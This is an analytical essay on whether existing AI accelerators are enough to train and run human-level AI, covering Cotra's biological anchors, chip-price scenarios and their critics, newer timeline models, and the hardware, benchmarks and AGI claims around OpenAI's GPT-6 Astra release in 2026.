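| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | At 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain's computing up to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 10²² |
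| Short horizon: up to 17 minutes | 15% | 10³² | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 10²⁶ |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 10²⁷ |
| Medium horizon: 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Long horizon: 12 days to 32 years | 20% | 10³⁷ | 1.4 × 10³⁴ | 10³¹ |
| Evolution: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 1.4 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁵ |

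Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the probability to all the anchors being too low. The lifetime anchor's median is well above the brain's raw total, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

A nine-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on Blackwell chips would need a cluster costing almost $700 billion. If that is the largest run possible on present hardware, software progress of 3-fold a year makes the median requirements of two anchors feasible, and these anchors carry 20% of Cotra's weight. At 10-fold a year, four anchors are feasible, carrying 60% of the weight. In Cotra's framework, then, whether present chips are enough for training depends mostly on how fast software has improved. This adjustment for software progress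 is crude, because each median sits in the middle of a wide range and gains measured on language models may not apply to every anchor.

### If chip prices stop falling

Cotra next estimated how much computing developers could afford. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better software would halve the computing needed every two to three years.

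Her starting point for 2025 was a $1 billion run at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, released that year, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. For the medium-horizon anchor, the date follows in four steps, if software halves the requirement every 2.5 years and 1% of GDP is $240 billion in 2025 and grows 3% a year:

1. By 2025, software has cut the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 7.5 × 10³³ FLOP.
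2. This is 1.9 × 10⁷ times what a developer can afford, a gap of 24.2 doublings.
3. Each year, cheaper chips close 0.4 doublings of the gap, higher spending 0.5 and better software 0.4. Spending reaches its ceiling in 2042, and the gap closes in 2044.
4. If chip prices stay at their 2025 level, only spending and software close the gap. After 2042 almost all the progress comes from software, and the gap closes in 2061.

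The table repeats the calculation for the short horizon, and for software that improves 3-fold a year from 2020 onwards.

| Anchor and software progress | Chip prices keep falling | Chip prices frozen in 2025 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, halving every 2.5 years | 2037 | 2043 | 6 years |
| Medium horizon, halving every 2.5 years | 2044 | 2061 | 17 years |
| Short horizon, 3-fold a year | 2029 | 2029 | 9 months |
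| Medium horizon, 3-fold a year | 2032 | 2033 | 17 months |

The same halt in chip progress can therefore delay human-level AI by 17 years or 17 months. The delay is longest when software progress is slow and spending reaches its ceiling before the gap closes, because nothing else can then make up for the halt. The shorter delays are somewhat optimistic because the calculation doesn't account for the computing power researchers need to find and test software improvements.

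Hardware matters more over a century. Cotra's model gives a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100, but 34% if chips improve at most 144-fold in total.

### Objections to the anchors

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. Evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in different ways, so he thought the computing that one used was a poor guide to what the other would need. He also expected some new idea to change the requirement, much as aeroplanes became possible within a few years of seeming impossible. The failure of the simplest anchor supports his first point, since Grok 4's training took about 800 times the raw computing of a 20-year childhood, yet the model had not learned everything a 20-year-old can do. The objection is weaker against the neural-network anchors, which take only the network's size from biology and base the amount of training on experiments with AI.

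Another problem is that the report's dates could be too early if computing is not the only major obstacle. Karnofsky, who relied on the report in his blog Cold Takes, acknowledged that it "acts as if" computing were the only one, and that this is probably not the case.

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett criticised Cotra's hardware forecast. The price of computing had halved only every three to four years from 2008 to 2018, which Barnett attributed to the end of Dennard scaling. He expected progress to stay that slow or slow further, and gave about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

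Barnett has so far been wrong about prices. Epoch AI's sales data for 2023–2025 show performance per dollar doubling about every two years or less, faster than even Cotra assumed. The end of Dennard scaling mostly hurt sequential programs, so it was a poor basis for predicting the progress of accelerators. One reader of Barnett's comment had already suggested that specialised chips, better networks and shorter number formats would make the price of AI computing fall faster than that of computing in general, at least for some years.

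Cotra's forecast runs to 2100, however, and three years of data cannot confirm it. Another reader, who works in the chip industry, noted that the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued, one factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by around 2080. Barnett's other criticism is also still valid. Cotra gave a range for the computing required but single values for prices, spending and software, so her dates look more certain than they are.

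### What the forecast got wrong

In February 2026, Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Crox had compared Epoch AI's data with Cotra's forecast and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson. Both forecasts were close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected software to improve about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%, a tripling. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for roughly three-quarters of the underestimate.

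Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because real tasks are harder to optimise than benchmarks. Alexander thinks the study misled her because its benchmark was easy and researchers had already made the simplest improvements on it.

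When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. These corrected rates are uncertain because published estimates of software progress vary widely, and the new date has yet to be tested.

Alexander argues that the anchors mattered less than critics thought. The highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He is less convincing when he rules out the shortest horizon because AI can already do tasks that take people hours. Cotra's horizon is the delay before useful feedback during training, and a model trained on quick feedback may still learn to do long tasks. If so, progress since 2020 is evidence for the anchors that have shorter horizons and need less computing.

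In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that Cotra would have adjusted another number if the software estimate had produced an implausibly early date. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because there was hardly any research on software progress at the time. The reader pointed out that Cotra had later shortened her forecast by changing about five other assumptions. Whatever her motives, a model that flexible cannot provide strong evidence for a particular decade.

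### Hardware in current timeline models

Newer forecasts rely less on the brain and more on measured AI progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become much better than the best people at almost all cognitive work. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it projects that AI will speed up research less before that point. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that the model has growth in both computing and research staff slowing over time.

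*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reduced this model to a few equations and tested how each parameter affects the predicted date. The largest delays came from changing how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how slowly automation rises as AI improves. The other parameters had modest effects. This is some evidence that a mild slowdown in chips would not move the date much, but weaker evidence about a complete halt, because METR varied each parameter only within a range it considered plausible.

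*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* studied the effect of slower growth in computing, using OpenAI's own forecasts of its computing. Within two families of open models, the length of task a model could complete rose steadily with its training compute on a logarithmic scale. By a rough estimate from the study's economic model, fixed hardware would stretch the doubling time of task length from 5 months to 6.4. AI would then take 51 months instead of 40 to get from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working year. The 11-month delay assumes that spending keeps growing at its recent rate.

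Epoch AI's GATE model includes a feedback loop that the short calculation leaves out. Automation raises economic output, some of the extra output pays for hardware research, and the better chips allow more automation. If chips could not improve, the loop would have to depend on software and on larger quantities of the same hardware, so the delay would grow with time.

All these forecasts measure hardware mainly by how much computing it provides. They are more useful for estimating whether a developer could afford enough Blackwell chips than for judging whether the chips' memory and the links between them would suit a system that nobody has designed.

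The brain estimates make it plausible that present accelerators could run human-level AI, but the anchors do not settle whether developers could train it on them. Neither shows when the necessary software will exist. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could reach 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, but nobody had a human-level program to run on it.

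## The chips behind the AI systems of 2026

By September 2026 some people in the industry believed a human-level AI system existed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and three days later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". If Huang was right, chips already in use were good enough to train such a system. How far this supports Altman's remark of October 2024 depends on which chips OpenAI used and what Astra can do.

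### From new chip to new model

Developers often keep their hardware secret. The table covers leading models whose chips are known and two whose chips are not. The last column measures time from October 2022 for Hopper and December 2024 for Blackwell, roughly when Nvidia began shipping each in quantity.

| Model | Launch | Training chips | Months after first shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | Hopper (H100) | 21 |
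| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Hopper (H800) | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 (Google) | December 2024 | TPU v6e | Not comparable |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Hopper (H100) | 28 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Mostly Hopper, exact mix undisclosed | 33 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | Hopper (H800) | 33 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Blackwell (GB200) | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Blackwell | 21 |
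| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | Not known | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | October 2026 | Not known | – |

Google can use a new TPU before any customer does, so its lag isn't directly comparable with other developers'. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and could have trained Fable 5.1 on any of them. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.3-Codex on GB200 racks but did not say whether it also used other hardware.

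The models of mid-2025 still relied on Hopper more than six months after Blackwell began shipping, which fits Fu's point that released models reflect older hardware. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer had heard that early trouble with Nvidia's new hardware made it harder to release very large models on time, and Brockman agreed. Hardware is not the only cause of the lag. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests because the model might be able to break into well-protected computer systems by itself.

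### 100,000 GPUs, not 100,000 racks

OpenAI said that it trained Astra in its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. It did not name the type of GPU, but Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72". Grace is the CPU that Nvidia pairs with Blackwell, and NVLink72 refers to the 72-GPU rack.

The 100,000 figure probably counts GPUs, though some outlets took it to mean racks. PC Gamer wrote of "server racks", and Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến* said the number meant complete systems, not individual GPUs. A hundred thousand racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs. At the $80,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per chip of recent data centres, they would cost $576 billion and draw 15 gigawatts, nearly as much as all 99 of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks combined. Huang also promised that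 400,000 more GPUs would come online next, which would add only about 6% to 7.2 million.

Brockman told Stratechery that this was OpenAI's first run on "more than 100,000 GPUs". At 100,000, the GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* both gave the figure correctly. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that Huang had first posted 300,000 and then deleted it. OpenAI gave only a lower bound, so the exact number remains uncertain.

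### What Astra can do

The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol was the company's previous leading model.

| Test | Subject | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar games | 99.9% | 7.8% | – |
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into attacks | 100% | 78.5% | – |
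| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work by typed commands | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |

Astra is a large advance on Sol, particularly at the games in ARC-AGI-3, where it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, however, it scored 61.2, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.7.

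Beyond its test scores, Astra has helped to produce new results in mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped to prove a bound of 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, changing a term that had stood for more than 80 years. OpenAI says that the model had already helped to solve other long-standing open problems. Very few people could produce such results, so at least in research mathematics, AI did not need a chip newer than Blackwell to reach this level.

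A model can do original mathematics and still fail at more than half of the tasks in AutomationBench. R&D World quotes Brockman describing current models as "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks and uneven elsewhere.

### Huang's declaration and Brockman's

Huang did not define AGI in the September post. He had also said in March that AGI was here, and according to Roytburg, he defined it then as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. No one has shown that Astra can do that. On an earnings call in August, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless, as TechSpot reports, and stressed that the industry needed more computing power.

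Nvidia, which had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, gains if customers believe its chips produce human-level AI. Huang could still be right, but Nvidia's interest is a reason to ask for evidence, which he did not provide. On the day of his post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

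Brockman was more careful. He told reporters that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Axios quotes him as saying, "I think it might be about this model." He told Stratechery that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. OpenAI also has an interest in the claim, but Brockman at least treated it as a matter of definition.

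The research firm Forrester agrees with Huang and has a stronger case, because it published its criteria a year before Astra. Forrester concluded in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra passes the first of four stages, in which a system works within one field under close supervision. Astra wrote its own software tools while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, without being asked. Forrester found it barely good enough at teaching itself and even weaker at collaboration. Many people would not call a system that needs close supervision human-level.

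### Objections from Marcus and from the bond market

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions". The criticism of the post is fair, but it does not show that Astra falls short.

Marcus had already helped to design a test. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

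- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-quality books
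- write Oscar-quality screenplays
- make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges will decide, and each task must use only modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

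The list is much harder than a test of whether AI matches a well-educated adult, which is how Roytburg presents it. Marcus and Brundage count four tasks as suited to ordinary adults, two as needing an expert and four as at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Passing takes eight tasks, including at least two from the hardest group, so almost no human would pass. A system that passed would be strong evidence of AGI, but a system could fail and still be human-level. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is relevant to the video-game task, but benchmark scores alone cannot settle the bet.

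Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks for signs of AGI in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect fast growth want to borrow and invest. Both push rates up. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates, so an economy heading for 10% growth would have real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and he attributes some of that to spending on data centres. They barely moved when Astra was released. He also cites a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks.

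This is good evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth soon. It is weaker evidence about Astra's abilities, because businesses may take years to put a capable system to work, and investors can be wrong. Halperin reads the fall in yields as a sign of disappointment, but investors who fear disruption from AI might buy Treasuries for safety, which would also lower yields.

Halperin also told Roytburg that he had asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and that it succeeded only after he had supervised it for three hours. But operating a computer is one of the things that Astra does better than GPT-5.6.

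### Altman's claim two years later

Whether any of this vindicates Altman depends first on the definition of human-level.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: a general language model | Yes, and so did models from before 2024 |
| Forrester: competent in one field under close supervision | Yes, narrowly |
| Huang in March 2026: can create a billion-dollar company | Not shown |
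| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult in ten areas | Not shown; lasting memory is the main doubt |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not shown; 41.4% on AutomationBench counts against it |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Undecided until the end of 2027 |
| Survey of AI researchers: every task, better and more cheaply | No |

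Under Forrester's definition of human-level AI, Astra is the best evidence so far on whether present chips are enough, and it leads to different conclusions about the running, training and timing claims. Astra provides little evidence on that question under the definitions it does not meet.

The claim about running the AI holds for the chips of 2026. OpenAI was selling Astra to ChatGPT subscribers and through two cloud companies before Rubin chips were available in quantity. At the standard price of $50 per million output tokens, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second costs $9 an hour, plus a charge for the tokens it reads. We know less about whether the Hopper chips of 2024 could run Astra well, because OpenAI has not disclosed its size. A very large model would answer each user more slowly on eight-chip Hopper servers.

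The training claim holds for Blackwell because OpenAI trained Astra on it. For Hopper, it depends on an estimate of how many H100s could have done the same work. By peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 GB200s equal about 250,000 H100s, which would also have roughly the same total memory and memory bandwidth. If OpenAI did most of the arithmetic in four bits, at the 2.8-fold speed-up that Nvidia's training method implies, matching it would take about 700,000 H100s working in 16 bits. Either number would have been expensive but possible, since manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025.

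xAI trained Grok 4 mostly on Hopper. Astra took less than twice Grok 4's estimated training compute if its run lasted 100 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, which OpenAI has not confirmed. A developer could therefore probably have trained something like Astra on the chips of October 2024. The main handicap would have been slower reinforcement learning on Hopper's smaller scale-up domain. This is an inference, because nobody did it and Astra itself was trained on Blackwell.

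The timing claim is wrong if "current hardware" meant the chips in wide use when Altman spoke. Those were Hoppers, and Blackwell, the next generation, had replaced them in the largest new clusters by the time Astra appeared. If Blackwell counts as current hardware, the claim holds, because Astra arrived before Blackwell's successor, Rubin, was in wide use. As of March 2025, Nvidia had scheduled Rubin for the second half of 2026, according to King and Ford in *Nvidia looks to expand AI reign with new chips, personal supercomputers*.

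Astra is therefore better evidence that AGI needs no chip generation after Blackwell than it is for Altman's original words, and only under the definitions of AGI that Astra meets. Altman's answer holds up better if it is read to mean that AGI doesn't need a new kind of machine, because Nvidia had already announced Blackwell by then, and Blackwell is the same kind of machine as Hopper.

### Do the remaining gaps come from hardware?

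The clearest human ability that Astra lacks is the ability to retain what it learns. Forrester observes that it loses what it learns during a session when the session ends. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a test based on a complex board game. The results suggested that AI systems struggle to learn from experience, though the test came out before Astra.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games, suggest that software is at least part of the problem. A model plays the games through a harness, a program that passes it information and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the harness from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, and 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, which gave it a better memory. The 37-point gain required no new type of chip, although OpenAI's harness may have used more computing per game.

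OpenAI now lets Astra keep written notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work. Brockman told Stratechery that two years ago people would have said such work needed very long contexts, but that notes and shorter contexts go "unreasonably far". Using notes reduces the need for better hardware, because they can sit in ordinary storage, while a long context takes up scarce accelerator memory. Notes may not be enough, however. If each copy of a model instead learned by changing its own parameters, the copies would need much more memory. Brockman regards the choice between these methods as a detail, and nobody has yet shown which one human-level learning requires.

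Training is a likelier explanation for unreliable work than the chips are. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that take people years, as long as the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. Its forecast for 90% reliability was tasks that take people only hours or days. The same chips handle work that is easy to check and work that is not, but the training signal differs, because a developer can automatically reward code that passes its tests but has no such measure for a good screenplay or a tactful colleague.

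Marcus and Brundage left physical work out of their bet partly so that the result would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. That hardware includes robots, which a faster accelerator would not provide.

Hardware has limited OpenAI in other ways. Brockman said the company was so short of computing power that it had to concentrate on fewer products, and it cancelled its video generator, Sora. More chips of any generation would have eased that shortage. OpenAI also charges twice as much for a mode that runs Astra up to twice as fast, and chips with faster memory and links could narrow that price difference.

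No published test has traced an ability that Astra lacks to a limit of Blackwell that a later chip would fix. This is only weak evidence that no such limit exists, because OpenAI keeps Astra's size, design and training compute secret, and outsiders cannot repeat the training run. A better test would be to train the same design with several times as much compute and see whether the missing abilities appear. Even if they did, this would not show that a new chip is needed, because more Blackwells could supply the extra compute.
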